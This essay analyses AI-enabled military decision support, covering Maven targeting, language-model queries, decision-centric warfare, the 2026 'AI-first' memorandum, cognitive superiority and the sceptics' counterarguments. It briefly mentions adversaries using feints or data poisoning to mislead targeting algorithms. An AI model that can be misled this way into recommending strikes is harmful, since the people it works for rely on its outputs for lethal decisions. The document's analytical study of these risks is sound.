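The next step is to pair the target with a weapon. The user selects the truck, and the system shows which aircraft, guns or missiles are in range. An algorithm proposes and ranks candidates, and the user can compare the time each would need, its distance and its fuel. Suppose a rocket battery could hit the truck in four minutes and an aircraft with a smaller bomb could hit it in twelve. The battery comes first if the ranking gives most weight to speed, but the aircraft comes first if avoiding damage to a nearby farmhouse matters more. Both rankings are reasonable, and the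 person who set the weights has already influenced the commander's choice.

A person then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on the live feeds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The steps before that decision are becoming more automatic. Rozouvan, who talked to Palantir representatives in May 2026, wrote in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company can automate parts of the process to the point where a person approves the target and the system makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon.

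The main gain is that one system now does the work of eight or nine, so people no longer have to carry detections between them. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises in 2023 and 2024, which found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. Some of that saving must come from twenty years of other improvements in computers and communications, and an exercise is easier than a war. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no error rates to support this. US forces have since used the system in the war with Iran.

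### What the language model adds

Language models entered Maven through another Palantir product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform. They let staff ask the database questions in ordinary English, such as which vehicles like this one have stopped near this road in the past week. Because the database stores objects, the model can turn the question into a query and summarise the result, whereas with a message network someone would have to reread a week of reports.

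A former technology chief for Maven told Manson that the models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret the enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. Other tools analyse documents that users upload, or let staff build their own assistants without writing code. One helps with the slow process of deciding which intelligence the United States may release to allies. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which works on Maven's imagery, credited the language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. CSIS repeats these figures from Manson's book without explaining how they were measured.

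These uses go well beyond recognising a truck, and some of their errors are harder to see. An analyst who disagrees with a yellow box can at least look at the picture inside it. But the phrase "vehicles like this one" in the officer's question could mean long trucks, trucks with tubes or vehicles that Maven has labelled as launchers. If the model uses the last meaning, its answer will look complete but leave out every launcher that the classifier missed. The officer can catch this by reading the query as well as the summary, if the software shows the query and he has the time.

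### Decision-centric warfare

Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, agrees that software should help commanders decide but rejects the aim of connecting every sensor to every shooter. He argues in *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War* that a capable enemy will jam the links, and that only part of the US military's varied equipment is useful in any one situation. He adds that the "failure" of network-centric warfare in the 2000s should have discouraged another attempt at awareness and control across a whole theatre.

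Clark and his colleagues call their alternative decision-centric warfare. Its central idea is "optionality", which means having more workable courses of action than the enemy and keeping them open for longer. They contrast this with ordinary planning, in which a staff predicts what will work best, commits the forces for it and assigns everything else to other tasks. That is efficient if the prediction is right but leaves the commander fewer alternatives if it is wrong. Their model is Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which many small, cheap and partly autonomous units replace some large ones and commanders combine them as needed.

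Five units can form 31 different groups (2⁵ − 1), and ten can form 1,023. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark argues that a human staff cannot review so many combinations in time and will fall back on habits that the enemy can predict. He therefore proposes "human command and machine control". The commander sets the tasks, priorities and limits and states which forces are available. The software then generates courses of action and estimates how likely each is to succeed.

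Clark and his co-authors at the Hudson Institute would also fit command to whatever communications survive, instead of building a network that survives everything. Command would go to the best-connected post that has a qualified person in it. Suppose jamming cuts the drone team, a rocket battery and two infantry companies off from headquarters. If the battery's captain can still reach the other three units and nobody else can reach more than one, she takes command of the group. A junior officer in her position has no planning staff, and the software on her own computer is meant to make up for that.

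JADC2's planners also expected to lose communications, and the Department of Defense told commanders to train for it. But JADC2's goal is still universal sharing, with preparation for interruptions, while Clark and his colleagues treat interruptions as normal and would spend most new money on decision tools.

Their evidence is weaker than their argument. Clark cites wargames in which teams with mosaic forces made decisions faster and on a larger scale than teams with traditional ones. But a wargame's rules determine how well software and radios work, so a good result is better evidence that the concept is coherent than that it would survive a real enemy. Extra options also help only if someone can tell the good ones from the bad, and most of the 1,023 groups will be useless for any given task. The captain's software would be working from information that gets older by the minute. The Hudson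 paper warns that an enemy could use feints to teach an unsupervised algorithm that bad plans succeed. Clark expects decision-making to matter most in limited confrontations, and writes that in a war of attrition the firepower and survival of individual units could matter just as much.

### The "AI-first" strategy of 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", which means redesigning their procedures as if current AI had existed when those procedures were created (Department of War, 2026). His memorandum was one of three issued that day on AI, data and innovation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's guide for contractors, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

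Seven pace-setting projects are each to have one named leader and give a first demonstration within six months. Agent Network, the closest to decision support, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". GenAI.mil is to give three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. The other five cover new ways of fighting, simulation, faster development of weapons from intelligence, deterrence and office work.

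The memorandum's section on data is mostly about enforcement. It invokes the "Data Decrees", five rules from an earlier memorandum, issued in May 2021, that were meant to make the department data-centric, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Data Plan* (2022). Each part of the department must hand over its data catalogue within 30 days. Anyone who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days. Officials had planned such catalogues in 2003 and again in 2020, so the order suggests that the department had still not finished them after more than two decades.

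The memorandum's most consequential passages concern speed. The latest commercial models should reach users within 30 days of their public release, and meeting that deadline becomes a main criterion for buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements that are not in statute, and testing and certification are among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The memorandum also states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without defining alignment. Frequent updates make sense when models improve as fast as they have recently. But a new model can make different mistakes, which tests of the old one do not reveal, and this schedule gives testers at most a month to find them.

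Hegseth also ordered that, within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". This soon affected Maven, whose language model was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic rejected the wording and kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court. CSIS reported in the spring of 2026 that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to supply technology for classified networks, but that it was unclear whose models, if any, would go into Maven. The dispute showed how much a decision support system can depend on a supplier that has its own views on how customers should use its product.

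In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, made Maven's position more secure by ordering that it become a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. He called AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the JADC2 effort. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for the 2027 financial year to fund Maven and a related system for managing fires.

### A theory of war or a way of building software

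Network-centric warfare and "data-centric warfare" are different kinds of concept, although the second sounds like a successor to the first. Network-centric warfare is a theory of how a force wins, with a causal chain from networking to mission effectiveness. The 2020 definition of "data-centric" describes how to arrange data and programs, and would suit a hospital or a bank equally well. The strategy applies it to budgets and personnel records as well as combat.

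Advocates of data-centric warfare mostly borrow the later steps of the network theorists' argument to explain why it should win wars. They add to the early steps, where the network theorists had assumed that people who received information would be able to use it. Clark's decision-centric warfare, by contrast, is a theory of war, since it claims that the side with more options will tend to win and that confusing the enemy can matter more than destroying his forces.

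The software claim is much easier to test. An engineer can measure how long a staff takes to reconcile three reports with and without a shared object, and count how often the staff mistakes two trucks for one. Even a large improvement on both measures would not show whether the commander chose a better target or whether hitting it helped to win the war.

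## The case for cognitive superiority, and what the phrase could mean

Well-organised data can help a staff see that three reports concern one truck. The staff must still work out what the enemy intends to do with the truck, preferably before the enemy works out how they plan to respond. The early network theorists placed this kind of thinking in a "cognitive domain". NATO made superiority in that domain a formal goal in 2021, when it approved its Warfighting Capstone Concept, which describes how the Alliance's armed forces should develop up to 2040.

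### NATO's definition and its reasons

Cognitive superiority is the first of five "warfare development imperatives" in the concept. The others are layered resilience (absorbing shocks and fighting on), influence and power projection, cross-domain command, and integrated multi-domain defence. In the public version, NATO defines cognitive superiority as an understanding of possible opponents, and of the conditions in which its forces will operate, "relative to the Alliance's own capabilities, capacities and objectives". This definition includes self-knowledge but doesn't compare NATO's understanding with the enemy's. That comparison appears in another passage, which sets six goals: to out-think, out-excel, out-fight, out-pace, out-partner and out-last any adversary. To out-think adversaries, NATO's forces must anticipate threats and understand the strategic environment better than those adversaries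 do.

NATO's planners want cognitive superiority partly because they expect rivals to compete constantly and in many places at once, for example by negotiating over arms control while attacking the Alliance in cyberspace. Someone has to connect such events to see what the rival is doing. The planners also think that opponents will challenge the technological lead the Alliance has long relied on, and that commanders will have to decide faster. Earlier understanding would give political leaders more options. The planners don't expect it to eliminate uncertainty, because they consider friction and the fog of war permanent features of war.

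When NATO explained the concept in *NATO Review* in July 2021, it added that the instant insight of great generals may be out of reach in a war that spans so many domains, so an organisation would have to supply what one gifted commander once could. The article also broadened cognitive superiority to include tools that let political and military leaders act rapidly, and the need to "safeguard decision-making in the modern information age". But the concept has a separate imperative for command, and the article puts resistance to "effects in the cognitive dimension" under resilience. The narrower meaning, better understanding, therefore fits NATO's scheme best.

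### Three meanings of one phrase

Other authors combine the meanings explicitly. *Why Cognitive Superiority is an Imperative* (Paulauskas, 2024) defines cognitive superiority as excelling in both understanding and decision-making, and traces the idea back to Sun Tzu's advice to know the enemy and oneself. Kestutis Paulauskas is a strategy officer at NATO's Allied Command Transformation, but was giving his own view. The Information Professionals Association's *Four Words* goes further, defining "cognitive advantage" as being better able than adversaries to understand the environment, make sound decisions, and shape what others perceive and decide.

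These abilities do not always go together. A staff may understand that the truck under the trees is a decoy but tell the aircrew too late to stop the strike. Another may reason well from reports that the enemy has faked. A third may be good at spreading rumours among enemy soldiers but not know where the enemy's launchers are.

### Understanding the situation better than the enemy

A staff has cognitive superiority in NATO's narrower sense if its beliefs are more accurate than the enemy's on the questions that matter. A truck's crew will always know better than enemy analysts whether the truck is a launcher, but the analysts may know better than the crew whether a drone has seen it. Neither side can be ahead on everything, so anyone who claims superiority has to specify which questions count.

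One way to measure accuracy is to have the staff write down each day the probability of events such as a particular launcher unit moving before dawn, and later compare the probabilities with what happened. The Brier score, a standard measure in weather forecasting, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The staff should also make forecasts about their own side, such as how many aircraft will be ready to fly the next morning. Paulauskas attributes Russia's failures in Ukraine partly to overestimating its own capabilities.

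A low score would show that the staff understands a good deal, but not that it understands more than the enemy's staff, whose forecasts are secret and may remain so until long after the war.

### Deciding better as people and machines together

In the second meaning, an organisation has cognitive superiority when it makes better decisions by combining people with software. Four US officers, Silver, Sick and colleagues (2026), argue in *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* that American forces have bought the software but not learned to use it. They say that staff officers who have spent decades with search engines type one question, get a poor answer and give up, instead of refining the answer over several rounds.

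Silver and colleagues describe three ways of dividing a decision between a person and software. Under *full delegation*, the software decides alone. Under *interaction*, one party's output becomes the other's input, as when an analyst reviews a target that Maven has detected. Under *aggregation*, the person and the software answer separately, and the organisation combines their answers. If the classifier gives a 92 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher and an experienced analyst gives 40 per cent, someone must already have decided how much weight each answer gets.

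As evidence for training people to use AI, the officers cite a study in which below-average performers improved by 43 per cent and above-average ones by 17 per cent. These figures match those of a 2023 experiment with management consultants, who did not face an enemy trying to mislead them. A more realistic test would give similar staffs the same military problems, with and without the software, while another team played the enemy. Judges who knew the true situation would score the decisions for quality as well as speed.

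Pfaff (2026) watched the 18th Airborne Corps experiment with AI-enabled targeting for four years. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, he concludes that the software redistributes cognition, the work of acquiring knowledge, across people, models, data and procedures, as well as speeding up the existing staff. Officers spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it.

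Pfaff opens with an invented case in which sensors detect armoured vehicles that are too far apart for a defence and too irregularly spaced for an attack. A model flags the pattern as unusual. The staff suggest that the formation may be a feint or may be protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They set the model to look for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation, and it revises its estimate as evidence arrives. Pfaff calls this abduction, reasoning from a surprising observation to the most plausible explanation and then testing it. He contrasts it with an older process in which separate staff sections compare reports by hand, though he admits that his version of that process is a straw man.

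Pfaff accepts that a good track record can justify trust in a classifier, because people can look at the image and check the label. He thinks a track record is a poor guide to whether a plan or an estimate of enemy intent can be trusted, because the best available plan may fail and a bad one may succeed by luck. He would therefore judge the whole arrangement of people and machines by how well it fits its environment. His example is a mosquito, whose limited cognition suits its surroundings well. On this view, decision advantage comes from adapting faster than the enemy, which may require more than deciding faster.

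He proposes thirteen measures in three groups:

- *Representational fit* covers how accurately and intelligibly the system shows the environment, whether it makes uncertainty visible, and whether its power use and radio signals expose the headquarters.
- *Inferential fit* covers whether its explanations are plausible, consistent with other knowledge, suited to the current situation and firm enough to act on.
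- *Output and adaptability fit* covers the quality of the resulting decisions and how well the staff and software learn from them.

Some of these would produce numbers. For spotting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision (*P*) is the share of flags that are correct and recall (*R*) is the share of real cases that the model flags. A classifier that flags 9 of a region's 10 launchers along with about 100 other vehicles has a recall of 0.9, a precision of about 0.08 and an F1 score of about 0.15.

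Other measures depend on the opinions of the people being assessed. Those people measure plausibility by scoring how well each hypothesis explains the evidence, so a headquarters that shares a false belief will rate the false explanation highly. Pfaff also recommends "cognitive resonance", a measure from Putnoki and Orosz that runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. Software that always agreed with a mistaken commander would score 1. Pfaff wants soldiers to challenge the software's recommendations, but designers would score higher on this measure by producing recommendations that soldiers see no reason to challenge.

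### Synchronisation instead of raw speed

Two short articles from the US National Defense University also reject the idea that the faster side simply wins. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, observe that the world keeps changing while a headquarters decides. They focus mainly on what people believe, whom they trust and what they tell one another, which they compare to a flock of starlings constantly changing shape. A quick decision based on a single observation may be out of date by the time anyone carries it out, while a slow one may miss the chance to act. They therefore want commanders to aim for "temporal synchronisation", keeping the organisation's understanding in step with its surroundings.

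In a simple model, launcher trucks stay in one place for an hour on average and leave at random times. The probability that a truck is still there *t* minutes after a sighting is *e*^(−*t*/60), which is 92 per cent after five minutes and 61 per cent after thirty. A strike that takes thirty minutes to arrange therefore requires another look at the target before the attack, however accurate the first report was.

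In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (2026), Murray and colleagues propose a new division of labour between people and machines. They write that machines currently help at the beginning and end of the decision cycle, people work through everything in between, and the organisation samples its environment only a few times. Under their scheme, machines would observe, orient and act at their own speed, within limits set by a commander who supervises the whole cycle. A person would still make the decision, because Murray and colleagues consider it unacceptable to give up accountability for the use of force in exchange for better synchronisation.

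The scheme would help with stale information but much less with misinterpretation, since a drilling rig that a classifier has labelled "launcher" is still mislabelled if the drone films it every second. Orienting and deciding are also harder to separate than the proposal suggests because, as Boyd stressed, orientation shapes the decision. A commander who receives a continuously updated interpretation from a machine keeps the authority to decide, but that interpretation has already determined much of the choice. Murray and colleagues support their case only by argument, with no experiment and no proposed way to measure synchronisation.

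### Cognitive warfare

The third meaning is protecting one's own thinking while disrupting the enemy's, which is usually called cognitive warfare. The definition of cognitive warfare is still in dispute. *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, a blog post by 360isr, quotes a 2023 NATO draft that defines it as activities that influence, protect or disrupt people's cognition to gain an advantage over an adversary. A reader commented that NATO had since rewritten the draft, and that the final version calls cognitive warfare "the fight for cognitive superiority". If the quotation is accurate, NATO now uses "cognitive superiority" both for understanding an opponent and for what the two sides fight over.

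Much of cognitive warfare is old. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, notes that subversion was central to the Cold War. It says the new elements are the scale of digital media and the targeting of whole populations as well as leaders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* predicts resistance from American officers who read Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, as a writer on physical violence and overlook his description of war as a clash of wills.

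A side would have cognitive superiority in this sense if it kept making sound decisions under deliberate deception while its opponent's decisions got worse. In *Building the Mental Golden Dome* (2026), James Davitch, a US Air Force colonel, proposes a way to test the first, defensive condition. He divides thinking into perception, judgement and decision-making, and asks whether a unit can take a target from detection to engagement while an opposing team feeds it false reports, imitation radio messages and deepfake orders.

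In the truck example, the opposing team might plant a radio intercept that seems to confirm a launcher. The assessors would ask whether the analysts spotted the fake, and whether the commander weighed the evidence properly and gave the right order at the right time. The test needs some possible targets that nobody should attack. Otherwise a unit could do well by engaging everything quickly, and one that correctly held fire on a drilling rig would appear to have failed.

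A force could actually measure this before a war, although only for deceptions that its own exercise planners can think of. Davitch's other measures are further from the goal. They include 95 per cent of personnel completing a course and the programme committing more than 90 per cent of its budget within the year, and a force could meet both without becoming any harder to fool. He expects such measures to be more useful at first, because they show whether the programme is on track.

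### Measures tied to the decision cycle

Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, make the most detailed attempt to define and measure cognitive superiority. They model it on air superiority, which lets a side operate without prohibitive interference but does not require control of the whole sky. In their definition, a side with cognitive superiority sustains a comparative advantage in protecting or degrading decisions, and can do so at will, faster than its opponent and at much better value for money.

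They sort what an analyst should assess into three families of attributes:

- *Objectives* are the effects that a side wants to cause or prevent. They include *decision degradation* (slower, worse or less confident decisions) and a *time horizon*, which may be acute (minutes to days) or chronic (weeks to years). A chronic campaign might make people distrust official statements, so that a later false report does more harm.
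- *Capabilities* include *adaptation*, the ability to adjust and recover while the opponent does the same, and *scalability*, the ability to spread or contain a message quickly.
- *Cost and efficiency* covers what each side has to spend. A false claim may take minutes to write and days to disprove.

For acute effects, Rushing and colleagues list signs of trouble at each stage of Boyd's loop, and a staff could count most of these signs from its own records.

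| Stage | What the attacker attempts | What the defender could record |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Flood the staff with true and false reports | Time needed to confirm critical facts, conflicting versions of events |
| Orient | Supply a misleading or emotional explanation | Disagreements over interpretation, repeated arguments about assumptions |
| Decide | Cause hesitation or overreaction | Time from incident to decision, reversals, departures from agreed thresholds |
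| Act | Provoke a harmful action or none at all | Delayed convoys, inconsistent public guidance, missed objectives |

They apply the scheme to an imaginary country, Norland, whose government is negotiating an agreement that would let allied forces use its bases. A hostile power, Red, wants to stop the agreement. After a real but ambiguous incident involving supplies, Red has 72 hours to cause confusion. The allied force, Blue, and its Norland partners must decide whether to pause convoys, impose curfews, publicly blame someone and keep to the ratification timetable.

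Red already has fake accounts and stories ready. It claims that foreign troops caused the incident, uses coordinated accounts to make the claim look popular, and switches to alleging a cover-up when Blue denies it. Blue has a small team that notices the campaign, but its training is patchy, and every public statement needs legal review and agreement between several offices. Blue decides slowly and pauses operations unnecessarily at least once. Rushing and colleagues conclude that Red has cognitive superiority, and recommend rehearsing checks and approving messages in advance.

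The case illustrates how an analyst would use the scheme but does not test it. Blue's delays and Red's success were written into the story, and the paper acknowledges that none of the indicators were measured. A test would need records from exercises or past operations and a prediction that could turn out false.

The indicators would also be hard to combine. Suppose one staff decides in ten minutes and is wrong 30 per cent of the time, while another takes twenty minutes and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The scheme provides no weights for deciding which has the advantage. Reversing a decision may be a sign of confusion or of an officer correctly changing her mind. The definition also requires much better value for money, but Rushing and colleagues argue that defence usually costs more than attack. A defender who spent heavily and continued to decide well would fail the definition, although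 they write elsewhere that such a defender can retain superiority.

### Intelligentised warfare

Chinese military writers describe warfare as "intelligentised" when AI becomes a main source of advantage. This stage follows an "informatised" one centred on networks and information. The sequence resembles the American shift from networks to decision-support software. Silver and colleagues write that China is pursuing a battlefield dominated by autonomy, with tools that cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds.

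Chinese authors also extend the idea to the mind. In *Cognitive Warfare*, Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues (2025) quote a prediction by He Fuchu, a vice president of the Chinese armed forces' Academy of Military Sciences, that operations would expand from the physical and information domains into consciousness, and that "the human brain will become a new combat space". These three domains are close to those that Alberts and colleagues described in 2001, but He Fuchu was mainly concerned with the mind as a place to fight rather than, like the Americans, with how commanders think.

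The blog 360isr quotes other Chinese military writing in which physical operations are the foundation and cognitive operations determine who finally wins. It translates one Chinese goal, *zhinaoquan*, as "mind superiority", though a more literal translation would be "command of the brain", modelled on *zhikongquan*, "command of the air". Rushing and colleagues use the same comparison with air power. The Chinese term belongs to cognitive warfare and has little to do with NATO's narrower aim of understanding a situation well.

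These quotations come secondhand from American officers and a blogger who wanted their own side to take the subject more seriously. They are good evidence that such ideas circulate in Chinese military writing, but weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces have adopted as doctrine or can do.

### Evidence before a battle

A staff can score its own forecasts or take Davitch's test in peacetime, but superiority also depends on how well the enemy would do, and the staff cannot test the enemy. Intelligence about the enemy's exercises, or a team that imitates the enemy, can only partly make up for the missing results.

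Victory is weak evidence of superiority, and defeat is weak evidence of its absence, although Paulauskas comes close to drawing such an inference about Russia. Suppose that better understanding raises a side's chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50 to 60 per cent, and that an observer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the side has it. After one victory, the observer should raise that probability to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 per cent. Few armies fight ten even battles, and even ten victories in a row would raise it only to about 86 per cent.

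Some definitions also make the inference circular. Paulauskas describes an ability that "enables out-thinking and out-manoeuvring the adversary". If being out-manoeuvred proves that a side lacked the ability, no defeat could count against the claim that cognitive superiority wins battles. Alberts and colleagues' definition of information superiority has the same flaw. Pfaff avoids this problem by separating good decisions from good results, but he concedes that no one can fully assess a decision until it has been carried out.

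Commanders can make a claim of cognitive superiority testable by writing down in advance what they think they understand better than the enemy. A headquarters might record that enemy launcher crews will move within an hour of hearing a drone, and that the enemy does not know its radio traffic is being read. The headquarters could check the first belief within days, but might need captured documents to check the second.

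## The case for doubt: uncertainty and enemy action remain

Most sceptics of networks, data-centric software and cognitive superiority accept that the equipment works. They doubt that it makes commanders much less uncertain, because an enemy has every reason to create new uncertainty and to attack the equipment itself. For example, a headquarters' accurate record of how launcher crews react to drones may be out of date a month later, because the crews are learning too.

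### War is not a market

Hammes wrote his answer to Cebrowski and Garstka in early 1998, while the United States was threatening to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections. He relied on two ideas from Clausewitz. *Friction* is the build-up of small difficulties that makes simple tasks hard in war, such as a flat battery, a grid reference mistyped by a tired clerk, or a relief crew that arrives late. *Fog* is the unreliability of what a commander knows. Businesses face both, but in war an opponent works to increase them.

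Companies usually leave a market when staying costs more than it earns, but people at war sacrifice lives for independence or religious belief and can't use a financial calculation to decide when to stop. The European powers fought on for two years after the stalemate of 1916, although no gain could have made up for their losses. Hammes asked how anyone could "lock out" a bomber willing to die in order to kill one Israeli.

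A more calculating enemy, even if overmatched, can refuse to compete in the business the Americans have chosen. Hammes drew this lesson from Saddam Hussein, who dispersed his forces, prepared to absorb the bombing and negotiated, accepting inspections only at the last moment. The threat arguably worked, since Saddam gave way, but the agreement broke down within the year, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December.

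His other main case was Mogadishu in October 1993. Network theorists pictured three grids, for sensors, command and weapons, and he argued that an enemy need defeat only one. Somali fighters defeated the sensors by living among civilians. American commanders did not know that the fighters had brought large numbers of rocket-propelled grenades into the city or had worked out a response to American raids. The Somalis knew where the Americans were based, which routes a relief force would take and how the Americans would react if a helicopter came down. Nineteen Americans died, and the United States withdrew. He judged that the Somalis had information superiority, though they had hardly any sensors.

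Hammes based his most ambitious argument on chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. If an error in the first measurement doubles every *D* hours, a forecast stays useful for *D* × log₂(*E*/*e*) hours, where *e* is the first error and *E* is the largest error the staff can tolerate. If the error doubles hourly and the staff can tolerate 16 times the first error, the forecast stays useful for four hours. Halving the first error adds only one hour, so better sensors would bring steadily smaller returns. But nobody has shown that battles are chaotic in this strict sense, and the enemy's forecasts would lose accuracy too.

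The network theorists' best reply is that they claimed only a relative advantage. Hammes himself granted that American sensors and precision weapons brought "enormous advantages in conventional war", so the two sides disagreed mostly about other kinds of war. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon*, a later assessment, concludes that network-centric warfare "didn't exactly fail", but that its advocates had too simple an idea of information dominance, especially against insurgents. It groups the theory with doctrines that seek "strategic paralysis", the collapse of an enemy through a few well-chosen blows. Early air-power theorists hoped for the same when they tried to calculate which factories to bomb to halt an economy.

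Hammes also advised planners to prepare for uncertainty, because a force that does so will still do well if its knowledge turns out to be nearly perfect, while a force that depends on perfect knowledge will lose without it. This advice is sound but understates the cost. Units that can fight without the network need their own sensors, larger stocks and better-trained junior leaders, and the money for these must come from elsewhere in the budget.

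His attack on lock-out applies only to network-centric warfare, because storing data in a common form involves no prediction about when an enemy will give up. But an enemy who hides is as much a problem for data-centric systems as for network-centric ones. A database could hold an accurate record of every pickup truck in Mogadishu without showing which ones carried grenades.

### An enemy who attacks the links

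Chinese officers studied the American victories that had encouraged the network theorists and concluded that they should attack the network. Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a RAND Corporation study of Chinese military textbooks and journals, traces the idea to the wars against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999. Yugoslavia gave in although much of its army had survived. Chinese theorists decided that modern war is a contest between "operational systems", each made up of command, reconnaissance, firepower, information warfare and support. In systems destruction warfare, one side can win by stopping the other's system from working, without annihilating its forces.

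The textbooks describe four kinds of target:

- *The flow of information.* Attacks on data links and important network sites leave parts of the force "information isolated".
- *Essential elements.* These are capabilities such as command and control, reconnaissance and firepower.
- *The architecture.* This means the physical nodes that provide those capabilities, which are spread over a wide area and may take many precise strikes to destroy.
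- *Tempo.* If a missile destroys a rocket battery just before its orders arrive, the staff must notice, find another weapon and begin the cycle again.

Chinese authors write that a well-linked force is worth more than the sum of its parts (1 + 1 > 2) and a damaged one less (1 + 1 < 2). Metcalfe's law, which ties a network's value to its number of possible links, similarly implies that a force that loses half its units loses about three quarters of its network's value, because it loses about three quarters of its possible links.

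Engstrom warns that many of the capabilities described in these texts were aspirations, and that China's armed forces did not yet consider themselves fully mechanised. They have since acquired more of the means to realise those aspirations. According to SpaceNews's summary of a December 2024 Pentagon report, China had more than 1,000 satellites, up from 36 in 2010, including over 360 for surveillance and reconnaissance. Freese (2025), in *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, found that systems confrontation had evolved but kept its underlying principle.

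In *The Siren Song*, Metrick, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, applies this to JADC2. Metrick argues that the programme invests in exactly what China has prepared to attack, and that faster decisions are no use to a force that cannot see or hear.

Faster staff work adds little when the data link is unreliable. Suppose a drone's link to headquarters works 30 per cent of the time, launcher trucks stay an hour on average and leave at random, and new software cuts the staff's work from ten minutes to one. The chance that the truck is still there when the order is ready rises from 85 to 98 per cent, but the chance that the link works and the truck is still there rises only from 25 to 30 per cent. If the link worked 90 per cent of the time, that combined chance would be 76 per cent even without the new software.

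Metrick would accept a less efficient force if it were tougher. Small groups of units would share as little data as possible, contact higher headquarters only now and then, and process data and make decisions as far forward as possible. His example is a missile that flies 1,000 nautical miles at six times the speed of sound against a target that moves every 20 minutes on average. Cutting the delay for data and command from five minutes to one raises the strike's chance of success from less than half to more than three quarters.

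Those figures depend on an unstated assumption about when the target leaves. The flight alone takes at least 15 minutes. If the target always stays for roughly 20 minutes and the sensors catch its arrival, saving four minutes can matter as much as he suggests. If it leaves at random moments, as in the calculation above, the chance of success rises only from about 37 to 45 per cent. A defender of JADC2 could also reply that the programme is meant to shorten delays. The real disagreement is over whether the long links will survive.

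The usual remedy is local processing, which means putting the classifier and its computer on the drone or with the battery. The unit can then keep identifying trucks when it loses contact with headquarters, but without the radar track and radio intercept that would have helped. Designers can also make a force lose performance gradually instead of all at once (graceful degradation) by giving each message several routes. If each route works 30 per cent of the time and they fail independently, at least one of four will work 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The extra routes add almost nothing if one jammer covers all four.

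Data-centric systems have a further problem when links fail. Under the CAP theorem, a shared database whose parts lose contact must either refuse some requests or let its copies disagree. A battery cut off from headquarters might record a vehicle as destroyed while headquarters still lists it as a live target and sends an aircraft. Refusing updates would keep the copies consistent but leave the battery without a usable record. Decision-centric proposals treat such disagreements as normal, but they cannot settle who may approve a strike, because authority over the most sensitive targets rests with people far from the battery.

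China's planners also want their operational system to be "seamlessly linked", which would make it a target for the same kind of attack. Hammes's objection to theories of paralysis applies to systems destruction warfare too, because an isolated American battery might keep fighting.

### Prediction is not judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that even if the links hold and the data are good, software would do only part of a commander's work and would make the rest more important. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) sets out the argument at length and divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. *Prediction* means filling in missing information from available information, so it covers both a classifier's label and a forecast that the truck will drive north. *Judgement*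 means specifying what the possible outcomes are worth, including the limits that a force must not cross.

Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a launcher, *B* the value of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of destroying a drilling rig. Striking is better than waiting, on average, when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). The threshold is 80 per cent if the harm is four times the benefit, and 95 per cent if it is nineteen times the benefit. With a calibrated score of 92 per cent, a commander in the first case should strike and a commander in the second should not. Improving the classifier would not determine *B* or *C* for either of them.

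The economic step concerns complements, goods that people use together. Cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. In the same way, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheaper prediction to raise the demand for good data and clear judgement, both of which are scarce in war. They sort tasks by how much of each is available:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines can take over (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
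| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

A commander can sometimes make the judgement in advance. JADC2's planners, for example, propose to pre-approve certain actions. Software can then apply one decision to many cases, which works as long as the cases resemble those the commander imagined. But, as Goldfarb and Lindsay write, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem", for instance by parking launchers beside schools or poisoning the data. Junior officers then have to make new judgements on the spot, and more people gain a say in each decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be longer and more controversial than the usual picture of rapid robotic combat suggests.

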